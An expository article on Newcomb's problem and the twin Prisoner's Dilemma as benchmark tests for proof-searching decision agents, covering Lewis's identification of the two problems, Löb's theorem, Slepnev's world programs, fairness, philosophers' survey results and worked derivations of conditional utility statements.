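# Newcomb's problem and the symmetric Prisoner's Dilemma as tests for agents that act on proofs

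## The two problems and the idea of an agent that acts on proofs

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose between actions. Newcomb's problem and the Prisoner's Dilemma are two of its best-known puzzles. Each offers a choice between two actions, and there is a short, plausible argument for each action.

Since 2010 a number of logicians and programmers have written these puzzles as computer programs, with the agent as a smaller program inside each one. The agent searches for mathematical proofs about what follows from each of its possible actions, then acts on what it finds. Newcomb's problem and the Prisoner's Dilemma against an exact copy are the usual first tests for such a design. An agent passes if it takes one box in the first and cooperates in the second.

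### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the problem around 1960, and the philosopher Robert Nozick first published it in 1969. A player faces two boxes, a transparent one that holds $1,000 and an opaque one that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The player may take only the opaque box (action 1) or both boxes (action 2). A reliable predictor has already forecast this choice. It put the million in the opaque box if it forecast action 1 and left the box empty if it forecast action 2. The player knows all of this except the forecast. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* lists the amounts as follows.

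| | Forecast: one box | Forecast: both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box (1) | 1,000,000 | 0 |
| Take both boxes (2) | 1,001,000 | 1,000 |

The argument for taking both boxes is that the forecast has already been made, so the player's choice cannot change whether the million is there. If it is there, taking both boxes yields 1,001,000 instead of 1,000,000. If it is not, taking both yields 1,000 instead of nothing. An action *dominates* another if it does better whatever the state of the world. Action 2 dominates action 1 because it yields 1,000 more in each column.

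The argument for taking one box starts from the predictor's record. Suppose the forecast is right 99 times out of 100, whichever action the player takes. People who take one box then receive 0.99 × 1,000,000 = 990,000 on average, while people who take both receive 0.99 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 1,001,000 = 11,000. Lewis (1979) calculated in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* that, if value is proportional to money, the predictor's reliability only has to exceed 0.5005 for one box to have the higher average.

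Each argument has a general theory behind it. *Evidential decision theory* weights each outcome by its probability given that the agent performs the action, so it counts what the action is evidence for and recommends taking one box. *Causal decision theory* counts only what the action would bring about. Since the choice cannot affect a past forecast, the causal theorist assigns a fixed probability p to the million being there and compares 1,000,000p for one box with 1,000,000p + 1,000 for both. The second amount is larger for every p, so the theory recommends taking both boxes. Philosophers still disagree about which choice is rational.

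### The Prisoner's Dilemma

Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, mathematicians at the RAND Corporation, studied a game of this kind in 1950, and Albert Tucker later added the story of two prisoners whom a prosecutor tempts to confess. Two players who cannot communicate each choose to cooperate (C) or to defect (D). *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) uses the payoffs 3, 2, 1 and 0. The row player's payoff comes first in each cell of the table.

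| | Other player: C | Other player: D |
|---|---|---|
| C | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| D | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Dominance favours defection. Against a cooperator, defecting yields 3 and cooperating yields 2; against a defector, defecting yields 1 and cooperating yields 0. If both players defect, each gets 1, although each would have got 2 if both had cooperated. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) defines the basic game only by the order of the payoffs: defecting against a cooperator beats mutual cooperation, which beats mutual defection, which beats cooperating against a defector.

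In the *twin Prisoner's Dilemma*, both players run the same program, and both know it. The causal theorist still recommends defection. Soares and Fallenstein calculate that if p is the probability that the other player cooperates, then cooperating is worth 2p and defecting is worth 3p + (1 − p) = 2p + 1. Defecting is therefore worth 1 more than cooperating for every value of p.

An argument from symmetry favors cooperation instead. Identical deterministic programs in identical positions return identical outputs, so the outcomes where one player gets 3 and the other gets 0 can't occur. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, so cooperation is better. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) traces this argument to Rapoport in the 1960s and quotes a later version by Howard, who compares the players to two good students who do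 the same sum and necessarily get the same answer. Howard had to assume that both players are perfectly rational and know this about each other. The argument doesn't need that assumption for copies of one program, because their identical text guarantees that their outputs match.

### One structure under two stories

The resemblance between the two debates is not an accident. Lewis argued that the Prisoner's Dilemma simply is two Newcomb problems side by side, one for each prisoner, and he showed it by changing the props. In his version each prisoner can reach out and take 1,000 dollars. A prisoner who leaves the thousand gets nothing for doing so, but the other prisoner receives a million. Seen by one of the two, the situation comes down to three facts:

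1. I can take a thousand or leave it.
2. I may also get a million, and nothing I do now has any effect on whether I do.
3. I get the million if and only if you leave your thousand.

Newcomb's problem shares the first two facts, but its third is "I get the million if and only if the forecast is that I leave my thousand".

To close the gap, Lewis argued that a forecast only has to be causally independent of the choice, so the predictor could make it before, during or after the choice. Nobody has to form a belief about the player either, since a machine could fill the box according to the outcome of some process that tends to match the choice. The best such process is a simulation, which puts a replica of the player in a replica of the player's situation to see whether it takes the thousand. The most readily available replica is another person in the same predicament, and in the Prisoner's Dilemma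 that person is the other prisoner.

The match then holds cell by cell.

| Own action | Forecast, or other player's action | Newcomb's problem | Prisoner's Dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| One box / C | One box / C | 1,000,000 | 2 |
| One box / C | Both boxes / D | 0 | 0 |
| Both boxes / D | One box / C | 1,001,000 | 3 |
| Both boxes / D | Both boxes / D | 1,000 | 1 |

The payoffs in the two problems can match in size as well as order. The *Prisoner's Dilemma* entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the same matrix with m for the million and t for the thousand, so the four payoffs are m + t, m, t and 0. Setting m = 2 and t = 1 gives 3, 2, 1 and 0. The Prisoner's Dilemma with these payoffs is therefore a Newcomb problem with 2 in the opaque box and 1 in the transparent one. The smaller box is worth relatively more here, which raises the break-even point. Lewis's formula, (1 + t/m)/2,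 puts it at 0.75, so the correlation argument favours cooperation only against a player who makes the same choice more than three times in four, and an exact copy always does.

Some philosophers, including Susan Hurley and José Luis Bermúdez, reject Lewis's identification of the two problems. The identification also does not settle which action to take. Lewis would have taken both boxes and defected, however alike the two players were. He showed that the two problems should get matching answers, so someone who takes one box because of the correlation should also cooperate with a sufficiently similar partner.

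Wolpert and Benford (2010) also argue, in *What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?*, that the two sides are analysing different games. On the one-box reading, the player sets the probabilities of the two choices, and the forecast follows the choice with an accuracy that the player cannot alter. On the two-box reading, the probabilities of the forecasts are already fixed, and the player chooses independently of them. Both readings fit the usual informal wording, but they cannot both hold in a single game. Writing the problem as a program removes some of this ambiguity. If the code computes the forecast by running the player's own program, anyone can inspect the link between forecast and choice. How the player, as part of that code, should reason about the link is still an open question.

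### A world program with the agent inside it

The programmer's version grew out of two informal proposals. Yudkowsky's *Timeless Decision Theory* treats the decision-maker as a computational process that may run in several places. His *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* summarizes the idea as choosing as though controlling the logical output of an abstract computation. Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory*, the starting point of what became updateless decision theory, describes a decision algorithm that has access to its own source code and must pick an output. Both proposals treat the decision as the output of an algorithm, wherever it runs, rather than as one physical movement in one place.

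Vladimir Slepnev made this precise in *What a reduction of “could” could look like* (2010), a post on the forum LessWrong. He credited Vladimir Nesov with the step between Dai's theory and his own formal version. The *world program*, U, takes no inputs, contains the agent, and returns the utility of the outcome as a number. The *agent*, A, is a program whose output is the action. Neither program uses randomness. The agent has the complete source code of U and of itself, so it can be uncertain only about what it has not yet worked out. The aim is to write A so that U returns as high a number as possible, for many different world programs, without knowing in advance which one A will meet.

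A decision problem usually gives the agent a table or function from actions to payoffs. Here, U takes no action as input. U() is a single fixed number, like the hundredth digit of pi, and the agent is not told which parts of U depend on it. A commenter on Slepnev's post gave an extreme case. U might run two programs that are written differently from A but always return what A returns, so that A's own text appears nowhere in U. The world still depends on the agent's choice, but only in the sense that someone who studies the three programs can prove that their outputs agree.

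If every call to the agent is visible, a cruder method works just as well. It replaces each call with the constant 1 and runs the result, does the same with 2, and compares the outcomes. Slepnev admitted this when a reader asked what his method added. But his method can recognise a differently written program that provably returns the same value as A, which the cruder method misses. Soares and Fallenstein consider it an advantage that nobody has to locate the agent in the environment first. The standard formal version of causal decision theory needs a diagram of causes with one node for the agent's action, and it can be hard to say where that node belongs if the agent runs on several machines.

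A is deterministic, so it returns exactly one action. Asking what would happen if it returned the other one means supposing something logically impossible, which Soares and Fallenstein call a *counterpossible*. The proof-searching agent avoids this question by looking for a simpler kind of statement.

### Statements about what an action implies

A *conditional utility statement* has the form "A()=a implies U()=u", where a is an action and u is a number. An example from Newcomb's problem is "A()=1 implies U()=1,000,000". The simplest form of the agent looks for proofs of such statements, records the utility it has proved for each action, and returns the action with the highest proved utility. Slepnev's 2010 version went through all proofs up to a fixed maximum length.

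In logic, "X implies Y" usually stands for the *material conditional*, which is false only when X is true and Y is false. X need not have anything to do with Y, so if X is false, "X implies Y" is true for any Y. Suppose that A in fact returns 1. Then "A()=2 implies U()=0" and "A()=2 implies U()=1,000" are both true, and so is the same statement with a billion in place of the thousand. In ordinary speech, "if you had taken both boxes, you would have got a billion" would be an implausible claim about what leads to what, but the material conditional does not mean that X leads to Y.

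An agent can therefore go badly wrong without believing anything false. A commenter on *What a reduction of “could” could look like* described a world that returns 1,000 after action 1 and 5 after action 2. Suppose the agent relies on a device that assigns probabilities to statements, and the device gives 99 percent to "A()=1 implies U()=1" and to "A()=2 implies U()=5". The agent compares 1 with 5, takes action 2 and receives 5, which is 995 less than action 1 would have returned. Yet both statements are true. The one about action 2 is true because the agent took action 2 and received 5, and the one about action 1 is true because its if-clause is false.

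This is why the agent looks for proofs rather than relying on truth alone. The obvious starting point for a proof is the text of U, which determines how the utility depends on the agent's output. Whether requiring a proof is enough of a safeguard depends on what counts as a proof and on how far the proof system can be trusted.

### Proof, consistency, soundness

The agent works in a *formal system*, S, which consists of axioms and rules of inference. The usual choice is Peano arithmetic, or PA, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers with addition, multiplication and induction. PA has no symbols for programs, but one can encode a program as a number and each step of its run as a calculation. "A()=1" then becomes a statement of arithmetic.

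A *proof in S* is a finite list of statements, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier statements by one of the rules. For example, if "X" and "X implies Y" are on the list, "Y" may come next. A computer can check whether a list is a proof.

S is *consistent* if it never proves both a statement and its negation. PA proves that 0 is not equal to 1, so adding "0 = 1" to it as an axiom gives an inconsistent system. A contradiction implies every statement, including every conditional utility statement, so an inconsistent system is useless to the agent.

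S is *sound* if everything it proves is true. Soundness is stronger than consistency. A sound system is consistent because a statement and its negation cannot both be true, but a consistent system can prove falsehoods. The standard example is PA with the axiom "PA is inconsistent" added. If PA is consistent, that axiom is false, but adding it to PA produces no contradiction, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

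The difference between unsoundness and inconsistency matters for agents in particular. If S proves that A will not return 1, and A then returns 1, S is unsound because it has proved something false. It is inconsistent only if it also proves that A does return 1. For an ordinary program, S can prove this by tracing the run step by step, but it may not be able to for an agent that consults an outside device. Slepnev's post *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011), which develops an idea of his and Nesov's, originally said at one point that S would be inconsistent. He changed the word to "unsound" after a reader objected.

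### The provability oracle and Löb's theorem

The device in that post is a *provability oracle*, an imagined source of correct yes-or-no answers to questions of the form "does S prove X?" If PA is consistent, for example, the oracle answers no when asked whether PA proves "0 = 1". An ordinary program can go through all the proofs in S and will eventually find a proof of X if there is one. If there is none, it will search forever, and no program can correctly decide, for every statement of PA, whether PA proves it. Slepnev gets the answers from a *halting oracle*, which correctly reports whether a given program ever stops, by asking it about a program that searches for a proof of X and stops when it finds one.

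Nobody can build such an oracle. Soares and Fallenstein accept this because they want to define what it means to choose the best action, not to provide a practical algorithm. The oracle also removes the need for a maximum proof length, an arbitrary number that does not come from the world program but might affect the agent's behaviour.

An agent that acts on proofs about its own actions soon meets statements about its own provability, and there intuition is a poor guide. One would expect S to prove "if X is provable in S, then X" for every X, since that only expresses confidence in S. *Löb's theorem* shows otherwise. Barasz and colleagues state it for any formal system S that includes Peano arithmetic. With □X for "there is a proof of X in S" and ⊢ for "proves", it reads:

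If S ⊢ (□X → X), then S ⊢ X.

So S proves "if X is provable, then X" only for those X that it proves anyway. When X is "0 = 1", this statement amounts to the claim that S is consistent. If S proved that claim, it would also prove 0 = 1, by Löb's theorem. A consistent S of this kind therefore cannot prove its own consistency, and an agent that reasons only within S cannot prove it either.

The theorem can also produce an action. Take a program that returns C (cooperate) if PA proves that the program returns C, and returns D (defect) otherwise. This program cooperates, although its text seems to favour neither output. PA proves from the text that if there is a proof that the program returns C, then it returns C. By Löb's theorem, PA therefore proves that the program returns C, so the program cooperates. Barasz and colleagues use the same step to show that two programs will cooperate with each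 other when each cooperates only on finding a proof that the other does.

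## Why these problems are used and which outcomes count as passing

Newcomb's problem and the symmetric Prisoner's Dilemma are useful tests because they are very small, but an agent can still fail them by misjudging which parts of the world depend on its output. Nobody devised either problem for proof-searching programs, and neither is very realistic. Jack Spencer, reviewing the collection *Newcomb's Problem*, writes that realistic cases might arise in monetary policy or elections, but he calls the familiar two-box version fantastical.

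### Two places where the output matters

A *call site* is a place in the text of the world program U where U runs the agent program A. Slepnev's world program for Newcomb's problem has two call sites. The first determines whether the million goes into the opaque box, and the second determines which boxes are paid out. In the twin Prisoner's Dilemma, one call site supplies the agent's own move and the other supplies its opponent's.

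Suppose an agent judges its options by varying only the output at the second call site. Action 2 then dominates action 1, so the agent returns 2. But it also returns 2 at the first call site, so the box is empty and U returns 1,000 instead of 1,000,000. In the twin Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent that varies only its own move defects, its copy does the same, and each gets 1 instead of 2. The failure shows in the number that U returns, so nobody has to study the agent's reasoning to notice it.

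The opposite mistake, varying only the first call site, can go unnoticed. The agent finds that the million depends on its choice, so it returns 1, which is the right action. But if it assumed that the second call would return 2, it expected 1,001,000 and receives 1,000,000. Because an agent can pass these tests with a wrong model of the world, a failure is more informative than a success.

Causal decision theory recommends varying one call site while holding the other fixed, since neither run of the program causes the other. Soares and Fallenstein note that the same trouble can arise with an imperfect predictor, although people often assume otherwise. In their example, an artificial agent plays a Prisoner's Dilemma against its own programmers, who can predict with 90 percent accuracy whether it will cooperate. If the payoffs are 3, 2, 1 and 0 and the programmers cooperate exactly when they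 predict cooperation, the agent averages 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 by cooperating and 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2 by defecting.

The standard tests nevertheless use exact copies. In a random environment, an action may have no single utility for the agent to prove. Soares and Fallenstein name random environments as one of the settings where their own proof-based agent has difficulty.

### Payoffs that depend only on the output

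Writers in this field call a decision problem *fair* if the payoff depends on what the agent does and not on how it reaches its decision. A world program U passes a simple check for fairness if it still returns the same number when A is replaced throughout U with any other program that returns the same output. Newcomb's problem passes because U uses only A's output. The twin Prisoner's Dilemma also passes, provided both players are replaced.

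A world program could read the text of A and pay out a million only if that text contains no search for proofs. Every agent of the kind studied here would then get nothing, whatever it returned, so a programmer could not use the result to judge whether the agent chose well. The forum post *Is Agent Simulates Predictor a “fair” problem?* (2019) uses a similar example, a world that punishes everyone except "alphabetical" decision theorists, who take whichever option comes first in the alphabet.

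Some people put Newcomb's problem in the same class, because the predictor also analyses the agent's algorithm. The usual answer is that the predictor uses this analysis only to find out the decision. The post accepts this answer for Newcomb's problem, but not for a variant in which the predictor is too weak to analyse some agents, because there the choice of algorithm does matter.

In a fair problem only the agent's output counts, so the possible results are 1,000,000 or 1,000 in Newcomb's problem, and 2 or 1 in the twin Prisoner's Dilemma. An agent passes if U returns the larger number. The payoff tables also contain 1,001,000 and 3, but the same program would have to return different outputs at its two call sites to reach them.

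Passing the second test requires no goodwill. Soares and Fallenstein point out that their agent cooperates although it cares only about its own utility.

### Proofs within easy reach

In the discussion below *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, a contributor uses "fair" in another sense, for problems whose conditional utility statements have easy proofs. Both tests are also fair in this sense, because the statement about each action follows from the text of U alone and can be proved without analyzing A. This matters because A is itself a search through proofs, and it is very hard to prove in S what such a search will not find.

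Participants in the same discussion considered the game between identical programs with identical payoffs trivial when an oracle is available. They thought games between different programs were moderately difficult, and for unequal payoffs they had "no foothold at all". The two tests are therefore easy compared with these other games. Short proofs of the correct statements exist, so a lack of proofs can't explain an agent's failure.

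A world program can be fair in one sense but not the other. The utility it returns may depend only on the agent's output, yet the program may be too complicated for S to prove anything useful about it. In such cases, Slepnev's agent is instructed to break down if it finds no provable utility for some action, with the comment that the universe is unfair.

### Why "always return 1" is not an answer

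Only the output counts, so the one-line program "return 1" passes Newcomb's problem. It gets the million without reading U. A program that always returns C likewise passes the symmetric Prisoner's Dilemma against its twin.

Suppose the only change to U is that the predictor fills the opaque box when it forecasts that the agent will take *both* boxes. Action 1 then yields 0 and action 2 yields 1,001,000, but the one-line program still returns 1. An agent that works out the consequences of each action from the text of U can switch to action 2 without being rewritten. The tests concern this ability, so the same agent code has to pass them and also do well in worlds its programmer has never seen.

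*Decision Theories* (2012), the first part of a series on LessWrong, turns this demand into a tournament. Each entrant submits one program to play a series of one-on-one games that the entrants don't know in advance. They know only that the expected payouts depend on both programs' outputs, that each program can read its opponent's source code and the game's code, and that no program can carry memories between rounds or rewrite itself.

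Some opponents are serious entries by people who want prizes for themselves. Others are included to test reactions, such as programs that always cooperate or an instance of Newcomb's predictor, which fits the format if the game rewards it for matching its opponent's decision. The field may also include exact copies of an entrant's own program. The entrant collects only the original's winnings, but the program can't detect whether it is the original or a copy, so it can't defect as one and cooperate as the other.

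Three rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, with the payoffs used so far, are enough to rule out a fixed answer.

| Entry | Against "always C" | Against "always D" | Against its own copy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always C | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Always D | 3 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| D against the two fixed players, C with its copy | 3 | 1 | 2 | 6 |

Unconditional cooperation passes the twin test but comes last here, behind unconditional defection, which fails it. To get 6, a program has to work out how its opponent's move depends on its own. In the first two rounds, the opponent's move doesn't depend on the program's.

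*Decision Theories* first considers a more cautious entry, one that always plays its part of a *Nash equilibrium*, a pair of strategies in which neither player would gain by changing strategy alone. This protects the entry from exploitation, but in the Prisoner's Dilemma the only equilibrium is mutual defection. The entry also misses chances to beat predictable opponents. In Rock, Paper, Scissors, the equilibrium is to play each move a third of the time, which only breaks even against an opponent that always plays Rock. A program that reads the opponent's code can play Paper and win every round.

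So the next agent in the series adds inference. It works much like Slepnev's 2010 agent, but falls back on an equilibrium if it can't prove a utility for every output. The series calls it "naive decision theory" because a valid proof can still lead it to the wrong choice.

One commenter objected that programs that can read each other's code are playing a "Prisoners' Meta-Dilemma", not the Prisoner's Dilemma. He argued that in a properly posed game, the way a player decides should lie outside the game. He has a point about the original story, in which the prisoners can't inspect each other's minds, so success in the tournament doesn't show that two ordinary prisoners should cooperate. The objection has less force for programs, because their code is part of the world they act in.

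### The objection that the test rewards irrationality

Causal decision theorists reject the criterion for passing because they think a test that fails agents for taking both boxes does not measure rationality.

One-boxers often taunt two-boxers by asking why they aren't rich if they're so smart. Gibbard and Harper (1978), in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, argued that if someone predicts behaviour very well and richly rewards the irrationality he predicts, irrational people will get rich and rational people won't. Lewis agreed in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981), writing that the riches were "reserved for the irrational". He argued that he and his fellow two-boxers never had a choice about the million, because it wasn't there when they chose.

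Lewis then asked whether his opponents should accept this moral too. Perhaps a predictor could penalise rational people under *any* theory of rationality, and the taunt would be no argument against anyone. He imagined a predictor who instead puts the million in the box exactly when he forecasts the choice that *evidential* decision theory condemns. If the theory condemns neither choice, the predictor never leaves a million. The player knows all this.

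Write p₁ for the player's probability that the million is there given that she takes one box, and p₂ for the same probability given that she takes both. Evidential theory favours one box when 1,000,000p₁ is greater than 1,000,000p₂ + 1,000, which means when p₁ is greater than p₂ + 0.001. Lewis went through the possibilities:

- If p₁ is less than p₂ + 0.001, the theory condemns taking one box. The predictor then rewards one-boxers, so p₁ is close to 1 and p₂ close to 0, which contradicts the assumption.
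- If p₁ equals p₂ + 0.001, the theory condemns neither choice. The box is then always empty, so both probabilities are effectively 0 and the required gap between them is missing.
- If p₁ is greater than p₂ + 0.001, the theory condemns taking both boxes. The predictor then rewards two-boxers, so p₁ is close to 0 and p₂ close to 1, another contradiction.

The imagined problem is impossible because announcing a reward for a choice makes that choice rational by evidential standards. The predictor can penalise evidential theorists only if they don't know about the penalty beforehand, whereas causal theorists can know about theirs and still incur it. Lewis called the dispute a standoff because he could consistently keep denying that one-boxers' riches were an argument for one-boxing, and they could consistently keep regarding them as a good one.

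### Which program ends with the most utility

Someone who uses the tests can reply that they are about which program to submit to the tournament, where all that counts is how much the program wins. A causal decision theorist can agree with that standard, because the programmer writes the code before the predictor examines it, which makes the code one of the causes of the forecast. Submitting a program that returns 1 therefore brings about a million, and submitting one that returns 2 brings about a thousand. On this reading, the pass mark implies nothing about what is rational once the boxes are full or empty.

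Soares and Fallenstein go further, holding that it is better to cooperate with one's copy even "in the moment" and that causal decision theory therefore fails to identify the best available action. They acknowledge that many decision theorists disagree. This stronger claim is the one Lewis rejects.

In terms of programs, one-boxers and two-boxers disagree about which edit of U represents the alternative action. Suppose A returns 1. Replacing only the second call to A with the constant 2 gives a program that returns 1,001,000, as the two-boxer says it will. Replacing both calls gives a program that returns 1,000. Both edited programs are well defined. The one-boxer objects that the first edit gives the two calls different values, which never happens when U runs A both times. The two-boxer answers that the box is already full when the second call runs, so an edit that also empties the box changes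 more than the choice.

One-boxers and two-boxers each concede points to the other side. Lewis, a two-boxer, conceded that one-boxers end up with their millions, that two-boxers know this in advance, and that his explanation of this convinces only people who already share his view. One-boxers accept the arithmetic of the dominance argument. By restricting their tests to fair problems, they also accept that wealth is not always a sign of good decisions, since a world could simply reward agents for choosing alphabetically.

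Later philosophers on both sides have tried to break the standoff. Wells, in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, defends the causal theorist's answer to the taunt by separating doing well because of one's opportunities from doing well because of one's decisions. In Newcomb's problem, one-boxers mostly face a full box and two-boxers an empty one, so their opportunities differ. Wells then constructs a new problem in which, he argues, the taunt succeeds against evidential theory. A programmer could dispute that the opportunities in Newcomb's problem differ, because two programs that take turns in the same U start from the same text, and any difference in the boxes comes from the programs. But that reply treats the contents of the box as the agent's doing, which the causal theorist denies.

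In *Riches and Rationality* (Gallow, 2021), a fictional two-boxer accepts that rationality should pay in the long run, but she measures rationality by the wealth a person creates rather than the wealth the person has. On the causal account, taking both boxes adds 1,000 to whatever was already there. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) argues against causal decision theory with two scenarios in which an agent that follows it voluntarily loses money. In the first, the agent makes a single choice with an expected loss. The second extends this to a series of choices over time that amounts to a *Dutch book*, a set of deals that together guarantee a loss. This puts more pressure on the causal theorist than the original taunt, which was only that somebody else got richer.

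Newcomb's problem is still debated in 2026. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) introduces it as two seemingly valid arguments with contradictory conclusions. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) addresses the choice between one box and two, and its references include Nozick's original paper, work on causal decision theory and a 2018 paper on functional decision theory, a successor to Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory.

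### What philosophers answer

In surveys, only a minority of academic philosophers choose one box, the passing answer, and the share is smaller among specialists. PhilPapers' *Survey Results* for 2020 give 31 percent for one box, 39 percent for two, and 31 percent for some other answer. These figures cover 1,071 people and leave out another 714 who skipped the question or didn't know the problem well enough. A LessWrong post, *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*, reports the decision theorists' answers separately, and *Why do theists, undergrads, and Less Wrongers favor one-boxing on Newcomb?* gives the figures from the first survey in 2009.

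| Survey and group | Respondents | One box | Two boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020, all philosophers | 1,071 | 31% | 39% |
| 2020, decision theorists | 48 | 21% | 73% |
| 2009, all philosophers | 931 | 21% | 31% |
| 2009, decision theorists | 31 | 26% | 61% |

PhilPapers warns against comparing the two years directly, because the surveys covered different populations and used different rules, so the rows don't show a trend. Within each year, though, decision theorists favour two boxes by a much wider margin than philosophers in general. They may know the arguments better, or people who already find causal reasoning convincing may be more likely to enter the field. We can't tell from the percentages which explanation is right, and the groups of specialists are small.

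*2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*, written by a committed one-boxer, calls the decision theorists "astonishingly wrong" and ranks the other fields by how well they would do in Newcomb's problem. Only specialists in aesthetics (14 people) and in Greek and Roman philosophy (17 people) preferred one box. Familiarity with computers doesn't seem to make philosophers prefer one box either. Among 18 philosophers of computing and information, 22 percent chose one box and 50 percent chose two.

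## Deriving the conditional statements from the text of the program

An agent that acts on proofs can't choose in Newcomb's problem until it has proved two conditional statements about its utility, one for each action. Both follow from a few lines of code, and their proofs are short enough to write out in full.

### The program for Newcomb's problem

Slepnev gives this world program in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, here without his comments:

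```
def U():
    box1 = 1000
    box2 = 1000000 if (A() == 1) else 0
    return box2 if (A() == 1) else (box1 + box2)
```

The transparent box is `box1` and the opaque one is `box2`. `A()` runs the agent, and `==` tests whether two values are equal. The expression `x if test else y` equals `x` if the test succeeds and `y` otherwise. The first call to `A` supplies the forecast and the second supplies the choice.

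The proof for action 1 goes as follows.

1. Suppose that A()=1.
2. Put 1 in place of both calls. The line for the opaque box becomes `box2 = 1000000 if (1 == 1) else 0`, and the last line becomes `return box2 if (1 == 1) else (box1 + box2)`.
3. Since 1 equals 1, `box2` is 1,000,000.
4. The test in the last line succeeds too, so U returns `box2`, which is 1,000,000.
5. Drop the supposition. What remains is "A()=1 implies U()=1,000,000".

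The proof for action 2 has the same steps and takes the other branch each time.

1. Suppose that A()=2.
2. Put 2 in place of both calls, so that both tests become `2 == 1`.
3. Since 2 does not equal 1, `box2` is 0.
4. The test in the last line fails, so U returns `box1 + box2`, which is 1,000 + 0 = 1,000.
5. Drop the supposition. What remains is "A()=2 implies U()=1,000".

The last step uses a standard rule of logic that if Y can be proved with X as a temporary premise, then "X implies Y" can be proved without that premise. A commenter on *What a reduction of “could” could look like* proposed this rule as the logician's version of the word "could", and noted that Douglas Hofstadter calls it the Fantasy Rule. The agent temporarily assumes an action inside the proof, but the finished proof doesn't depend on any assumption about what the agent will do.

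These derivations assume a value for A's output instead of running A. This matters because A has to find the derivations itself. If A ran U to learn what U returns, U would run A, which would run U again, without end. Another reader of the same post raised this worry about a Prisoner's Dilemma between identical agents. Slepnev answered that his agent goes through proofs and never calls itself.

### A matching program for the twin Prisoner's Dilemma

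Slepnev says that his result carries over easily to the symmetric Prisoner's Dilemma, but he doesn't write out the program. With the payoffs 3, 2, 1 and 0 it can look like this:

```
def U():
    payoff = {(C, C): 2, (C, D): 0, (D, C): 3, (D, D): 1}
    return payoff[(A(), A())]
```

The line that begins with `payoff` is a table. Each pair gives the agent's own move and then its copy's move, and the number after the colon is the agent's payoff. The last line calls A twice and looks up the result.

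| Step | Suppose A()=C | Suppose A()=D |
|---|---|---|
| Replace both calls | `payoff[(C, C)]` | `payoff[(D, D)]` |
| Look up the entry | 2 | 1 |
| Drop the supposition | A()=C implies U()=2 | A()=D implies U()=1 |

The agent compares 2 with 1 and returns C. U records only one player's payoff, but both players get the same payoff when their moves match. A program written from the copy's side would therefore yield the same two statements.

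*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) takes the same approach with diagrams. Its causal diagram of this game has a separate node for each player's action, so changing one action doesn't affect the other. In its "logical" diagram, both actions depend on a single node for the algorithm, so changing that node changes both. The paper adds that nobody yet knows how to draw such a diagram for an arbitrary environment. The proof-searching agent works from the text of U and doesn't need one.

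### What the derivations rely on

Apart from the rules for reading a program and one addition, the derivations use three facts:

- Both call sites name the same program.
- A program returns the same value each time it runs.
- 1 and 2 are different numbers, and C and D are different moves.

One supposition can settle both calls because both call sites use the same function. This also makes these programs a mild test, as the discussion of *Difference between CDT and ADT/UDT as constant programs* (2012) showed. The post models a causal decision theorist as a program that replaces every computation it can't carry out with an unknown variable, then chooses the best value for the variable that stands for itself. If U calls the same function twice, the same variable x appears in both places. Setting x to 1 gives 1,000,000 and setting it to 2 gives 1,000, so even this causal agent takes one box.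 The post's author therefore held that a proper model of the symmetric Prisoner's Dilemma needs a second function with a different name and the same source code. The causal agent then assigns that function its own variable and defects. A proof-searching agent facing such a program must also prove that the two functions return the same value.

PA can prove by induction on the steps of a program's run that the program always returns the same value. Two runs start in the same state, and each state determines the next, so the runs never differ. If an agent uses a provability oracle, the oracle's answers must also be the same in both runs. Slepnev thought it was enough for S to prove that the oracle gives identical answers to identical questions, without proving that the answers are correct.

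The derivation would fail at its second step if A tossed a fair coin at each call, because a single supposed value would no longer cover both calls. All four combinations of forecast and choice would be equally likely, and U would return (1,000,000 + 0 + 1,001,000 + 1,000)/4 = 500,500 on average. To avoid misleading proofs, a reader of *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* suggested giving the agent a tiny chance of acting at random. The reply was that the copies would need correlated random variables, which is not very realistic in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

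One of the two Newcomb derivations fails without the fact that 1 and 2 are different. In the program above, the derivation for action 2 needs this fact because the test `2 == 1` has to fail. Slepnev's 2010 version tests whether the agent returned 2, so there the derivation for action 1 needs it. The two versions pay the same amounts for outputs 1 and 2, but for an output of 3 the program above would pay 1,000 and the 2010 version would pay 1,000,000.

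A's output is fixed, and 1 and 2 are different, so A doesn't return both. *UDT with Known Search Order* (Benson-Tilsen, 2014) explicitly requires, in its general model, that the agent's description of its environment be clear enough for S to prove such facts easily. It also requires the world to be *transparent*, meaning that S can prove the correct conditional utility statement for every action. Transparency has to be assumed in a general model, but the derivations establish it for these two programs.

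### The same proofs for every agent

No step in the derivations uses the code of A. Slepnev makes the same remark about his Lemma 1, which consists of the two Newcomb statements. His complete program includes the code of A, but the proofs do not use it.

Both conditional statements hold for any agent placed in the program. If A is the one-line program "return 1", both statements hold, and U returns 1,000,000. If A is "return 2", both statements still hold, and U returns 1,000. They hold even if A never returns. U never finishes in that case, but "A()=1" and "A()=2" are both false, so each implication is true.

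One could therefore state the result once for all programs. For every program X, if X returns 1, then U with X at both call sites returns 1,000,000, and if X returns 2, then U returns 1,000. A commenter on *What a reduction of “could” could look like* proposed axioms of this form. They are attractive because some programs return 1 and others return 2, so both halves of each axiom describe cases that occur. The agent could then pick the action of the program for which U returns the most, without supposing anything false about itself.

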